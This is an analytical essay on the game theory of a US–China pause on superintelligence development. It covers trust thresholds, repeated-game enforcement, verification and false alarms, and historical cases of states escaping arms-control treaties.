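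The post treats building nuclear weapons as a prisoner's dilemma and using them as a stag hunt. In its example, a state that strikes first gets −2, because the victim retaliates, while mutual restraint gives 0. If the other side is going to strike, striking as well gives −4 instead of −5, because it may destroy some of the enemy's missiles. With AI, the catastrophe takes the place of retaliation. A closer parallel to AI is the wartime fear that the first atomic test might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists calculated that the chance was small, but if it had been large enough, no country would have wanted to build the bomb once it was sure that nobody else would.

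The post also identifies a case, called deadlock, in which no treaty would help. If one side is much more likely to win, it may prefer a race to a mutual pause. For example, if *W* and *L* are 1 and *D* is 9, a state with a 70 percent chance of winning prefers the race as long as *p* is below about 4 percent. An American president who thinks the country is far ahead and the danger is a hoax may be in this position. Punishing violations wouldn't persuade such a president to join a treaty, because the president would prefer to race even if everyone complied.

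### How much trust a pause needs

In a stag hunt, a state should pause if it is sure that its rival will pause too, but states are never sure. The post calls verification and assurance the hard part but doesn't estimate how much assurance would be enough, so the figures below are a new calculation from its payoffs.

Let *t* be the probability that A assigns to B pausing, and keep *W* and *L* at 1. If B races, A loses 1 − *p* by having paused. If B pauses, A loses *pD* − (1 − *p*) by having raced. Weighing the two losses by their probabilities, A should pause when

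*t* > (1 − *p*) / *pD*.

With *D* at 9, the results are as follows.

| Chance of catastrophe | Payoff from racing alone | Payoff if both race | Payoff from pausing alone | Trust needed to pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5 | −0.45 | −1.4 | No amount is enough |
| 12% | −0.2 | −1.08 | −1.96 | 81% |
| 20% | −1 | −1.8 | −2.6 | 44% |
| 50% | −4 | −4.5 | −5 | 11% |

If the estimated danger is 12 percent, the race is already a stag hunt, in which both states prefer pausing together to any other outcome. But a state should still race if it sees a 25 percent chance that its rival will cheat. If the estimated danger is 20 percent, the state should pause even if it sees a 50 percent chance of cheating. A small change in the estimated danger therefore greatly changes how good inspections have to be.

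Ash's worry about losing doesn't affect the threshold, but it does raise how much a state must trust the other side before it will cooperate. If the harm from losing is 3 instead of 1, the trust needed at a 20 percent risk rises from 44 to 62 percent. A state that dreads domination can still be in a stag hunt.

Each state also has to consider how much the other trusts it. Suppose each will pause only if it is at least 81 percent confident that the other will comply, and B learns that A puts B's chance of complying at only 70 percent. B should then expect A to race, so B should race too, even if it had intended to pause. This calculation assumes that a state that pauses while its rival races cannot respond. If it could detect the violation and restart its own programme in time, it would need less trust to pause.

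### What happens when one side is ahead

The LessWrong post treats the rivals as equals, while Roussel and colleagues allow one to be ahead. Their model has four variables: the gap in capability between the states, the winner's advantage, the harm from an uncontrolled superintelligence, and uncertainty about whether anyone can build one. They set the value of a safe win at 1 and measure the harm from losing control, *C*, relative to it. The winner's advantage runs from 0, where the loser shares fully in the benefits, to 1, where the loser gets none.

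In the model by Roussel and colleagues, each state either pauses, with no risk of catastrophe, or races, with a 15 percent risk if it wins. They base the 15 percent on surveys of AI researchers, including one of more than 2,700 people in which between 38 and 51 percent saw at least a one-in-ten chance of disasters of this magnitude. The surveys support 15 percent as a rough estimate of the danger from advanced AI, but they didn't compare racing with pausing, so they don't support setting the risk at 15 percent for one and zero for the other. If both states pause in the model, they still compete until one of them wins safely.

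The model produces four "strategic worlds".

| World | What the states do | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Safe Harmony | Both pause | Catastrophe costs too much for racing to be worthwhile |
| Trust | Both pause or both race | Each wants to match the other, as in a stag hunt |
| Subversion | The leader pauses and the laggard races | The laggard sees a chance to overtake a careful leader |
| Preemption | Both race | Each fears the other's advantage more than catastrophe |

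The prisoner's dilemma arises in the Preemption world. Roussel and colleagues find that this world is dominant when the states are nearly level, because cutting corners is most tempting then. By their formulas, with a winner's advantage of 1 and low technological uncertainty (0.1 on their scale), a state that races while an equal rival pauses raises its chance of winning from 50 to 82 percent. A leader with a 90 percent chance of winning without racing gains only about 8 percentage points by racing, which isn't worth a 15 percent risk of catastrophe.

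In that lopsided contest, the laggard can raise its chance of winning from 10 to 33 percent by racing while the leader pauses. A wide gap therefore makes the leader more willing to pause and the laggard less willing. With the same settings, a mutual pause between equals is stable once *C* is above about 1.6. If one state would win nine times out of ten, *C* has to exceed about 3.7 before the laggard will keep the pause. At parity, both states have a reason to race, but a mutual pause also requires the least fear of catastrophe. If American models keep their lead of several months, China is more likely than the United States to need an additional reason to comply.

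Two other changes make a pause between equals easier. If the winner's advantage falls from 1 to 0.7, the required *C* drops from 1.6 to about 0.8. Doubling the technological uncertainty has almost the same effect, because a state that doubts it can win by sprinting has less reason to sprint.

*The Selfish Moratorium*, the same team's essay about the model, says that investment and competitive rhetoric suggest the major powers still think racing is worth the risk. That may be true, but both states also race in one of the two equilibria of the Trust world, so their spending doesn't show whether they have crossed the threshold. A better clue would be whether they make offers that depend on the other side's restraint, as Anthropic did when it proposed a mandatory wait several times longer than the one it adopted alone.

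### Trust or sabotage?

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the race to superintelligence is a "trust dilemma", its term for a stag hunt. The paper accepts two assumptions made by people who want the United States to race: that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational and want above all to survive. It argues that these assumptions make racing extremely dangerous, even for the state that is ahead.

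The first danger is war. If a rival is about to gain a decisive advantage, attacking its data centres may look safer than waiting. Secrecy might prevent this, but such a large project would be hard to hide, and if spies can get in, they can also steal the research and keep their own country from falling behind. The second danger is losing control of the AI. The third is that whoever controls the AI could overpower their own government, so an American victory might end American democracy rather than protect it.

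The argument about losing control matters most for the threshold. An AI can give one state a decisive advantage only if its abilities leap ahead before other states catch up, and such a leap would leave researchers little time to learn how to control the AI. A bigger prize, *W*, would therefore tend to come with a bigger danger, *p*, so a hawk who raises the estimate of *W* to justify racing should usually raise the estimate of *p* too.

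Katzke and Futerman illustrate the dilemma with payoffs of 10 for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 if both race and 0 for being the only one to hold back. With these payoffs, cooperation takes little trust, since a state should hold back if it sees more than an 11 percent chance that its rival will do the same. Cooperation takes far more trust in their other example, where the United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control if it builds and a 20 percent chance that China will build if it doesn't. If being at China's mercy is as bad as losing control, the United States should build. It should hold back only if it is more than 90 percent sure that China would too.

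*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, RAND, 2025) models two countries that choose between a baseline and an accelerated pace. In the model, one of them is certain to develop AGI, meaning AI that can replace human thinking on most or all economically and militarily relevant tasks. The first to do so gets *A* and the second gets *B*. If only one accelerates, the slower country has a chance *x*, below one half, of being first. If either accelerates, both countries' payoffs fall by *c* because of the added danger.

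By accelerating alone, a country raises its chance of being first from 0.5 to 1 − *x*. The race is a prisoner's dilemma if

(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*,

and a stag hunt if *c* is larger. For example, let *A* be 10, *B* be 2 and *x* be 0.2. The left side is then 2.4. If acceleration adds a 10 percent chance of catastrophe, the catastrophe has to cost more than 24, or three times the difference between coming first and second, for restraint to be stable.

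Abraham and colleagues leave open which side of the inequality the United States and China are on, so despite its title, the report doesn't find that the race must be a prisoner's dilemma. On either side, a country that expects its rival to accelerate should accelerate too. This is partly because the model treats both countries as facing the full danger as soon as either accelerates, so the second adds none by following. In another version of the model, countries earn money from ordinary AI progress before AGI arrives. If they earn more at the baseline pace than they would by accelerating, restraint is easier to sustain, especially when AGI seems distant.

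Root, also at RAND, is more pessimistic. In the opening model, the players sabotage each other even though cooperation would produce the most economic growth. Adding powerful new weapons, allowing preemptive strikes or repeating the game makes the rivalry worse. The effect of repetition is surprising, because repeated dealings often help people keep promises. Only the shared risks from misuse, misalignment or the spread of dangerous AI ease the rivalry.

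Katzke and Futerman count the threat of a preemptive attack as a reason not to race, while Root finds that it adds to instability. Both can be right. A state deciding whether to start a project has more reason to refrain if a rival might bomb the project. Once both states have projects, each also has a reason to strike before the other does.

The main disagreement is over how much states want to win, rather than just avoid losing. Katzke and Futerman assume that states seek security, not dominance. If that is literally true, *W* is zero, and so is the threshold *W*/(*W* + *D*), so any chance of catastrophe makes the race a stag hunt. The assumption seems too convenient, given that the White House called its 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race* and that in 2024 Amodei wanted a coalition of democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". But a pause can be stable even if *W* is above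 zero, as long as it is small compared with the expected harm. A government that took extinction seriously would probably think *W* was that small.

### Who thinks the danger is real?

The results of these models depend on how much risk each government perceives. The LessWrong post points out that Amodei and Musk have both put the chance of catastrophe at 10 percent or more, while Altman and Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, have said that it isn't zero. It concludes that, given the companies' own views of the risk, cooperation with China should be possible. That is reasonable for the companies, but governments sign treaties, and Trump was calling the danger a hoax as recently as September.

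If the two governments disagree about the danger, what the treaty has to do depends on the less worried one. Suppose Washington puts *p* at 20 percent and Beijing puts it at 5, with the other payoffs as in the trust table. Washington wants reassurance, but Beijing does better by racing, whatever Washington does. An honest inspector could not reassure Washington, because Beijing would have a reason to cheat. The treaty would have to punish cheating or convince Beijing that the risk is higher.

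It isn't clear that China sees the same prize either. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the policy institute IAPS, notes that influential people in China seem more likely than those in the United States to doubt that today's language models will scale to superintelligence. A reader commenting on *The Selfish Moratorium* goes further and argues that the race is mostly an American idea and that China mainly wants cheap models throughout its industry. If so, China might agree to ban superintelligence because it would be giving up little. But it would be complying out of doubt rather than fear, and an American breakthrough could quickly remove that doubt.

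Roussel and colleagues argue that perceived risk is rising. They cite the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, which drew more than 30,000 signatures, the declaration that 28 countries signed at Britain's AI safety summit that year, and the safety institutes that followed. These show that officials had begun to discuss the danger, but none of them required a government to give up much, so they are poor evidence that any government thinks the danger is large enough to justify giving up the chance to win the race.

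### When the loser's AI is dangerous too

The LessWrong post assumes that the first superintelligence prevents or defeats any later one, so only the winner's AI can cause a catastrophe. Suppose instead that both racers finish and that each AI has an independent chance *p* of causing one. If *p* is 20 percent, the risk of at least one catastrophe is 36 percent. A mutual race is then worth −3.24, while pausing as the other side races is worth −2.6. A state should then pause whatever its rival does, because joining the race adds a second source of danger.

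With *W* and *L* at 1 and *D* at 9, this happens whenever *p* is above about 11 percent. The race is then a stag hunt only between 10 and 11 percent, and above that the sides hardly need an agreement to reassure them. This case is extreme because two AIs built by similar methods might fail together, and a winner would probably try to stop the loser from finishing. In a reply to a reader, the post's author agrees that relaxing the assumption can produce a game in which both sides simply prefer to pause, depending on how likely the loser's AI is to cause a catastrophe.

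An agreement becomes harder if the risk, *p*, is higher when both states race than when only one does. The post uses the same *p* in both cases, although Armstrong and colleagues showed why competition makes developers less careful. Suppose a state that races alone can take its time and faces a 5 percent risk, while a mutual race carries a 20 percent risk. Racing alone is then worth 0.5, which is more than a mutual pause is worth. But if the other side is already racing, pausing is worth −1.4 and racing is worth −1.8, so it is better to pause.

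This is the game of *chicken*, named after the contest in which two drivers speed towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. Each state wants to convince the other that it won't stop. An agreement would have to punish a state for racing alone, because one side's restraint wouldn't reassure the other into holding back too. Abraham and colleagues consider chicken unrealistic for AGI, but in their model, one country accelerating is as dangerous as two. They acknowledge that strategies could change if a second accelerating country raised the risk further.

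### Leaders who play their own game

The people in a government have their own payoffs. Roussel and colleagues note that an American party in power is also competing to win the next presidential election, and may choose what helps it within four years over what helps the country in the long run. A leader who signed a mutual pause could lose an election because of it, even if the pause were an equilibrium between the two countries.

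A commenter on the LessWrong post suggests that getting superintelligence soon might let an ageing leader live for a very long time instead of dying of old age. Such a leader could value *W* far more than the country does and might accept a risk that most citizens wouldn't. The author doubts that government leaders think this way now, but considers it quite possible that company heads do. Nobody has good evidence on this, and a model with one payoff per country can't include a leader's separate payoff.

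### How decisive is winning?

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) set out the prisoner's dilemma as supporters of racing see it. Each state gets 4 if it races alone, 3 if neither races, 2 if both race and 0 if only the other races. These payoffs make sense if whoever controls AGI first can dominate everyone else. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that even the winner could do so.

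If the advantage isn't decisive, the losers can catch up, and several of them together may be able to resist the winner. According to Katzke and Futerman, a decisive advantage would require AI to improve so quickly that rivals had no time to respond. It would also require AI to undermine nuclear deterrence, since even a much weaker country is dangerous if it can still destroy several of the winner's cities. A seven-month lead could matter a great deal if AI advances that fast, but it would matter much less if the benefits spread gradually through armies and economies, as the benefits of industrialization did.

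Doubts about a decisive victory can greatly reduce the trust a pause requires. If the value of winning and the harm from losing both fall from 1 to 0.3 while the harm from a catastrophe stays at 9, the threshold drops from 10 percent to about 3 percent. At a 12 percent risk, a state then needs only 24 percent confidence in its rival instead of 81 percent. Such doubts can therefore help a pause as much as better inspections.

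Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also argue that a state's own conduct affects whether its rival races. They concede that racing might be warranted if the rival were certain to race, but they find such certainty implausible. A government that announces a race to dominance gives its rival a good reason to start racing. In July 2025 they didn't think a race to AGI was under way. That judgment is harder to defend after the spending and rhetoric of 2026, although companies and governments can spend heavily on AI without aiming to dominate the world.

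Governments could also deliberately make winning the race less decisive. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that the United States make its AI systems more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces, without trying to win the race or slow it. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr proposes resilience and mutual restraint as an alternative to threatening preventive war. If a country could survive coming second, it would have less to fear from a rival cheating on an agreement, and the rival would have less to gain by cheating.

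## When repeated dealings keep a promise

In the original weapon table, each state chooses only once. But governments deal with each other for decades, and if one cheats, its rival will remember. The prospect of losing future cooperation can make restraint the better choice even in a prisoner's dilemma.

In *The Evolution of Cooperation*, the political scientist Axelrod (1984) calls this prospect the shadow of the future and measures it by the weight a player gives the next move compared with the present one. The weight is below 1 because people prefer rewards sooner and the relationship may end before the next move. For example, a president who values next year 90 percent as much as this one, and sees a 10 percent chance that the agreement will end before then, gives next year a weight of 0.81.

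In Axelrod's main example, each player gets 3 points per move if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. The opponent plays *tit for tat*, cooperating on the first move and then copying the other player's previous move. If each move counts 0.9 times as much as the one before, a player who always cooperates scores 30 and one who always defects scores 14. If each counts only 0.3 times as much, the scores are 4.3 and 5.4, so defecting is better.

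### How soon cheating has to come to light

Suppose the states in the weapon table choose again every period, and the payoffs accrue each time. Mutual restraint is still worth 0, building alone 1 and mutual building −1. A cheats, B finds out after *k* periods, and from then on both build for good. If *d* is the weight on each next period, A gets 1 for *k* periods and −1 for ever after, which adds up to

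(1 − 2*dᵏ*) / (1 − *d*).

Keeping the promise is worth 0, so A keeps it as long as

*dᵏ* ≥ 1/2.

The last column of the table shows how much A must trust its rival before it will risk restraint when *d* is 0.9. This threshold is (1 − *dᵏ*) / *dᵏ*, found by comparing A's payoffs against a rival that keeps the promise with its payoffs against one that builds from the start.

| Periods before discovery | Weight needed on each next period | Trust needed if the weight is 0.9 |
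|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 11% |
| 2 | 0.71 | 23% |
| 4 | 0.84 | 52% |
| 8 | 0.92 | No amount is enough |

The quantity *dᵏ* is the weight A puts on the period when B finds out, relative to today. If that weight is less than one half, A will cheat, even though the punishment lasts forever. Slow detection gives the cheater more periods of gain and delays the punishment. It also makes honest states more nervous, because a victim loses 2 per period until it notices.

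More frequent inspections can make up for a government's impatience. A government that values next year only 40 percent as much as this year will cheat if inspections take a year to uncover violations. If they take three months, it values the time of discovery about 80 percent as much as the present, and complies. Axelrod concludes that arms control is stable only if violations are discovered before the cheater has gained too much for the victim's response to deter it. He also recommends dividing a treaty into many small steps, so that cheating on any one gains little compared with the steps still to come. Henry Kissinger did this after the 1973 war, when Israel withdrew from the Sinai in stages matched to Egyptian moves towards normal relations.

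Jervis observes that an indefinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma can be analysed much like a stag hunt. The weapon example supports this. With a weight of 0.9 and discovery after one period, a lone cheater gets a total of −8 and its victim gets −11, while a race from the start gives each side −10. Each side now does best to show restraint if the other does, but building is still the best response to building.

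All this takes B's response for granted, although a government that discovers a violation may hesitate.

### When the cheater can win outright

Axelrod assumes that no player can eliminate the other or leave the game. A successful AI breakout might violate this assumption by giving one side a lead that the other can never close. The victim would then have no later rounds in which to punish the cheater. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) includes this possibility in its model of an AI agreement. A government that starts advancing in secret is committed until the round ends, and a breakout that inspectors find too late is "absorbing", meaning that it ends the game. Only timely discovery and response can stop the cheater.

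To add this to the weapon example, let *Q* be the chance that the cheater wins decisively before B finds out. A decisive victory takes effect at the moment when punishment would otherwise have begun, and is worth *v* per period from then on. The condition for restraint becomes

*dᵏ* ≥ 1 / (2 − *Q*(1 + *v*)).

If *Q* is zero, this is one-half, as before. In the next table, *v* is 10, so a decisive victory is worth ten times as much per period as building alone.

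| Chance of winning before discovery | Weight needed, discovery after 1 period | Weight needed, discovery after 4 periods |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| 2% | 0.56 | 0.87 |
| 5% | 0.69 | 0.91 |
| 8% | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| Above 9.1% | No weight is enough | No weight is enough |

In the ordinary repeated game, a patient enough state always complies. Here patience stops helping once the chance of victory passes 1 / (1 + *v*), because a patient state gives more weight to the lasting benefits of victory as well as to the lasting harm of an arms race. The table also understates the effect of slow detection, since it holds the chance of victory fixed. If a secret project has a 2 percent chance of success in each period, four undetected periods give it nearly an 8 percent chance, and the weight a state must place on the future to comply rises from 0.56 to 0.97.

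Drafters can try to change *Q* directly through the type of agreement they choose. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a paper on mechanisms for enforcing rules on AI chips, discusses which type of agreement would least increase the first defector's chance of winning the race. It suggests that an agreement based on such rules might be more stable where even a brief large-scale violation could be decisive.

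Repeated dealings restrain only states that expect a tolerable future, so a state that is losing may be the most tempted to defect. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) used a race with a prize of 4 points in each round and 100 at the end. An unsafe move took a player 1.5 steps forward, while a safe one took it 1 step and lost it 1 point. The game lasted nine rounds on average, so the final prize far outweighed everything a player could earn from the rounds, and players who fell behind turned to unsafe moves. An experiment with points can't establish how governments would behave, but Axelrod describes a similar case from 1941, when American sanctions were steadily weakening Japan and its leaders attacked Pearl Harbor rather than wait until their position was worse.

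The value of victory also depends on whether the winner keeps control of its AI. Suppose a safe victory is worth 10 per period and a catastrophe is worth −90, the same nine-to-one ratio as in the earlier trust table. At a 12 percent risk of catastrophe, *v* is −2, which is worse than the arms race that follows discovery, so the chance of a breakthrough makes cheating less attractive. Below a risk of 11 percent, that chance makes cheating more attractive, so the problem of the decisive final round is worst among governments that think AI is fairly safe.

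### False alarms

So far we have assumed that B never accuses A wrongly, but real evidence is noisier. A data centre's power use may jump because of a new commercial product, or a researcher may move to a military institute for personal reasons. If each side abandons the agreement whenever it sees a suspicious sign, the agreement will eventually end even though nobody broke it.

The length of the punishment involves a trade-off. Suppose a state cheats for one period and then stops. If the other side notices, both build for a fixed time before returning to the agreement. The results below use a weight of 0.9 and ignore the small effect of false alarms on the incentive to comply.

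| How long both sides build | Chance of detection needed to deter | Cost to each side of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 period | No chance is enough | 0.9 |
| 2 periods | 58% | 1.7 |
| 5 periods | 27% | 3.7 |
| For ever | 11% | 9 |

The permanent punishment deters cheating even when inspectors miss eight violations out of nine, but punishing an innocent state by mistake even once destroys the agreement. The two-period punishment does much less harm in that case, but it won't deter a state that thinks it has an even chance of escaping notice.

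Frequent inspection makes permanent punishment more dangerous. If one inspection in a hundred produces a false alarm, an agreement with annual inspections and permanent punishment has a 90 percent chance of surviving ten years of perfect compliance. With monthly inspections, the chance falls to 30 percent. Monthly inspections do detect violations sooner, but drafters who want that benefit need a way to investigate an alarm before anyone acts on it.

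Game theorists submitted strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma to Axelrod's computer tournament. Tit for tat won the original round against thirteen other entries and a program that chose at random. Axelrod then reran that round with a 1 percent chance that a player would misread each move. Players defected much more, but tit for tat still won. Its weakness was that one misreading could set off an echo, a long series of alternating retaliations. Axelrod's remedy is to respond promptly with slightly less than the provocation. He cites a proposal that the United States move one division to Europe for every three that the Soviet Union mobilised there.

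That advice suits states that could survive being cheated, because, as Jervis explains, they can wait to see what a rival does. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain could let an aggressor reveal its intentions before acting, because the Channel gave it time. Austria had strong neighbours, and waiting that long would have put it in grave danger, so it wanted to intervene early, even in other states' domestic affairs. A government that believes a few months' lead in AI would be decisive is in Austria's position. It can't wait for clear evidence, so it will respond to innocent conduct more often.

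Agreements may therefore be more likely to collapse from suspicion than from successful cheating. The LessWrong post *five counterintuitive insights from plan a* rates the breakdown of a deal on a coordinated slowdown as a bigger and more underrated danger than covert projects.

### Is a pause impossible?

*Why I Think Pause is Impossible*, the 2026 post that calls pausing a dominated strategy, makes the most sweeping case against the view that repeated play can sustain cooperation. It argues that a pause would require four conditions, none of which holds for AI: the game continues indefinitely, compliance can be verified, pausing is rational under uncertainty, and uncertainty favours caution.

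**The game has to continue.** Under the *folk theorem*, sufficiently patient players can sustain cooperation in a repeated game. The post argues that the theorem fails for AI because one player could cross a capability threshold beyond which its advantage reinforces itself. Rivals would then give up competing, and the game would end.

The theorem can hold even when the game is certain to end, although the post says it requires a positive chance that the game will last forever. A relationship with a 10 percent chance of ending each year, for reasons nobody controls, is certain to end eventually, but its members can still cooperate because they don't know when. In a prisoner's dilemma with a known last round, both players would defect in that round, so neither would have a reason to cooperate in the one before it, and so on back to the start.

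A footnote to the post makes the better point that a breakout is an ending somebody chooses and profits from. The calculation with *Q* supports this, but it also makes the result depend on how likely a cheater is to win before discovery. The post assumes that a state could do so in any given period, though a breakout may take years. If a project has to get past six inspections, each with an independent 30 percent chance of exposing it, its chance of staying hidden is only 12 percent. The chance could be higher if the inspections aren't independent, since a method of concealment that works once may keep working.

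**Compliance has to be verifiable.** The post argues that a covert project can look exactly like ordinary AI development or safety research until it crosses the threshold. It says that AI programmes leak almost no evidence, unlike nuclear programmes, which leak it over time. The post takes its mathematics from a companion essay, *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities*, which distinguishes the probability that a bridge will fail from the probability that AI will kill everyone. It concludes that no monitoring could separate compliance from cheating with "canonical confidence".

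Deterrence doesn't require that kind of confidence. In the weapon examples, a detection chance of 11 to 58 percent was enough, depending on the punishment, though those figures would be higher if the prize for cheating were decisive. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) likewise argues that sceptics want futuristic technology to make a deal cheat-proof, when the United States and China could simply give auditors comprehensive access to the major AI companies.

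Governments can also choose rules that make cheating easier to see. A reader of the pause post suggested banning the most advanced chip factories and giant data centres. The post's author agreed that these are much easier to check than software, but said that the threshold is a level of capability, which a better algorithm might reach with permitted hardware. This part of the post's argument still holds. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which relies on tracking chips and limiting the scale of training, argues that the agreement would be technically sufficient today but acknowledges that advances in AI could weaken it.

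**Pausing has to be rational under uncertainty.** Since nobody knows the probabilities, the post applies a rule called *minimax regret*, which selects the option with the smallest worst-case regret. A state's regret is the gap between what it got and what the best choice would have given it. The post argues that a state that pauses might end up permanently subordinate to a rival with superintelligence, while a state that cheats risks only a limited penalty if its rivals find out.

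This leaves out the regret of building something that kills you. Suppose the payoffs are still 1 for winning, −1 for losing and −9 for catastrophe, and that either everyone can control AI or no one can. The worst regret from pausing is 2, when the state could have won safely but lost. The worst regret from racing is 9, when its rival paused and its own AI caused the catastrophe, so the rule now favours pausing. If the state might have succeeded where a careless rival failed, the worst regret from pausing rises to 10 and the rule narrowly favours racing again. Because the rule ignores probabilities, a detail like this can reverse its result, so it can't show that pausing is irrational. Even when the rule favours racing, pausing isn't a dominated strategy, because a dominated strategy has to do worse in every case.

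**Uncertainty has to favour caution.** According to the post, a hiker who is unsure about an avalanche can wait, but a state that waits could lose its sovereignty if a rival cheats. To wait, it would need to be sure that the chance of cheating was very close to zero. Every state knows that its rivals are under the same pressure, so they all defect early.

Whether a state must be nearly certain of its rival before it pauses depends on the game. In the trust table, a state that feared catastrophe enough would pause despite serious doubts about its rival. The post claims that its conclusion holds however dangerous a state believes superintelligence to be, but its argument treats victory as a prize. When a reader challenged this, the author accepted that the prize becomes a lottery if the winner may face devastation, but replied that the verification problem stays the same, because nobody can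 tell whether a rival is using its computers for safety research or for cheating. That is a fair point about inspection, but it doesn't show that a state would still be tempted to cheat if winning might bring devastation.

The author's other worry in that exchange is harder to answer. A pause may select for reckless defectors, because the people most willing to break it are those who least believe in the danger. Fear of catastrophe can keep most governments in compliance and still fail to restrain one that doubts the danger. For that government, the agreement has to work as it would in a plain prisoner's dilemma, by detecting defection early.

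The post ends by tentatively suggesting that the United States and China develop AI jointly, so that no single country crosses the threshold first. In the weapon example, this would lower *v*, the value of a decisive victory. If *v* fell from 10 to 2, the chance of winning at which no amount of patience can prevent defection would rise from 9 to 33 percent.

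## How states have escaped arms-control agreements

In the weapon table, a state can defect only by building the weapon it promised not to build. In practice, governments have escaped agreements in several ways. Some moved the competition to weapons their treaty didn't cover, and some built the banned weapon in secret. Others followed the rules until they were ready to leave, and a few of the strongest left when they no longer liked the agreement. Inspections mainly guard against secret violations.

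### Competing in what the treaty leaves out

The Washington Naval Treaty of February 1922 stopped a race to build battleships. The United States, Britain and Japan agreed to hold the tonnage of their largest warships to a ratio of 5:5:3, which meant scrapping some ships and cancelling others. Saving money was a principal motive. Fanning notes in *Peace and Disarmament* (1994) that the navy was the largest item in Japan's national budget after the First World War. The parties kept these terms. Roger Dingman writes in a history for the U.S. Naval Institute that over the next five years navies scrapped ships precisely as the treaty directed.

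The treaty limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns, but Naval History and Heritage Command's *Washington Naval Treaty* confirms that it did not limit the number of cruisers. American naval advisers had considered cruiser numbers and, according to Fanning, had hoped to get twice as many as Japan. After 1922, navies built cruisers right up to the limits on size and guns, as a student history published by StMU Research Scholars describes. The first American class built under the treaty displaced just under 10,000 tons and carried ten 8-inch guns.

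This all happened in the open, since a warship takes years to build in a public shipyard, but closing the gap still took eight years. The three powers met at Geneva in 1927 to limit cruisers, and failed. Britain wanted to keep seventy of them, Japan wanted a better ratio than it had accepted for battleships, and an American admiral threatened the Japanese with an arms race backed by "unlimited wealth". Congress then authorised fifteen more large cruisers. The three agreed on a cap only in 1930, at London, when the Depression was straining their budgets. EBSCO's *London Naval Treaty* gives the allowances for heavy cruisers as 180,000 tons for the United States, 146,800 for Britain and 108,400 for Japan.

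The competition soon shifted again after the London treaty. The treaty distinguished heavy cruisers from light ones by gun size, so Japan built four large "light" cruisers, each with fifteen guns of about 6 inches. In 1939 and 1940, after the treaties had lapsed, Japan replaced those guns with ten 8-inch guns per ship. It also expanded its naval air force, which no treaty limited.

In 1972, fifty years after the Washington Naval Treaty, the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) produced a five-year freeze on launchers for long-range missiles. Launchers were practical to count because satellites could photograph silos and submarines. The freeze left the Soviet Union with about 2,400 launchers and the United States with about 1,700. It didn't limit how many warheads each missile could carry. In 1970, the United States had already deployed the first missiles with several warheads that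 could be aimed at separate targets, known as MIRVs.

By 1977 the United States had 496 submarine launch tubes holding Poseidon missiles with around ten warheads each, nearly 5,000 in all. Over the decade, each superpower more than doubled its strategic warheads while keeping to the freeze. The American lead lasted only a few years. The Soviet Union began testing MIRVs in 1973, and its missiles were bigger. By the early 1980s it had 308 SS-18s carrying up to ten warheads each, enough to aim almost three at each of the 1,054 American silos.

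That ratio made the escape more dangerous than a simple increase in numbers. If an attacker needs two warheads to be sure of destroying a silo and each missile carries only one, the attacker uses two missiles to destroy one and ends the exchange worse off. With ten warheads per missile, one missile can destroy five, so shooting first starts to look attractive to both sides. Henry Kissinger, who had negotiated the freeze, said in 1974 that he wished he had thought through the implications of a MIRVed world more carefully.

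Both superpowers had foreseen the problem. In 1970 each proposed a ban on MIRVs on terms the other was sure to refuse. The Americans insisted on inspections inside the Soviet Union, while the Soviets, who had not yet tested a MIRV, wanted a ban that still allowed testing. The SALT II treaty capped missiles with multiple warheads in 1979, but the US Senate never ratified it.

The damage a loophole does depends on how much of the banned advantage a state can get through it, and these two gaps differed greatly. A 10,000-ton cruiser was a poor substitute for a 35,000-ton battleship, so the naval treaty still saved a lot of money and slowed the race. Additional warheads were an excellent substitute for additional missiles, so the SALT freeze restrained much less than one would expect from the number of launchers.

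### Violating in secret

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975, bans developing, producing or stockpiling germs and toxins as weapons, but it does not provide for inspections. A state that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The United States had already given up its biological weapons in 1969, partly because it doubted their military value. Refraining was therefore close to a dominant strategy for the United States, and it seemed to give up little by joining a ban without inspections.

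While the Biological Weapons Convention was awaiting entry into force, the Soviet government set up Biopreparat, a biological weapons organisation that posed as a civilian maker of drugs and vaccines. Ken Alibek, its former deputy head, put its staff at more than 30,000, and estimates for the whole programme, including military and agricultural laboratories, reach about 60,000. The programme's plants could have produced hundreds of tonnes of anthrax in wartime.

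In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military compound in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The US government publicly doubted this explanation, but some prominent Western scientists found it plausible. Proof came first from Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran an institute at Biopreparat, part of the Soviet bioweapons programme, and defected to Britain in 1989, fourteen years after the Biological Weapons Convention entered into force. Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992, after the Soviet Union had dissolved. Russia then agreed to let American and British teams visit its laboratories, but the visits stopped within a few years, and no outsider has ever inspected its main military sites.

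It's hard to say what the Soviet Union gained from its secret biological weapons, since they couldn't deter anyone who didn't know about them and it never used them in a war. Alibek recalled that his colleagues took it for granted that the Americans were cheating too. If he was right, the lack of inspections did harm both by hiding Soviet cheating from the Americans and by leaving the Soviets with no way to learn that the Americans had really stopped.

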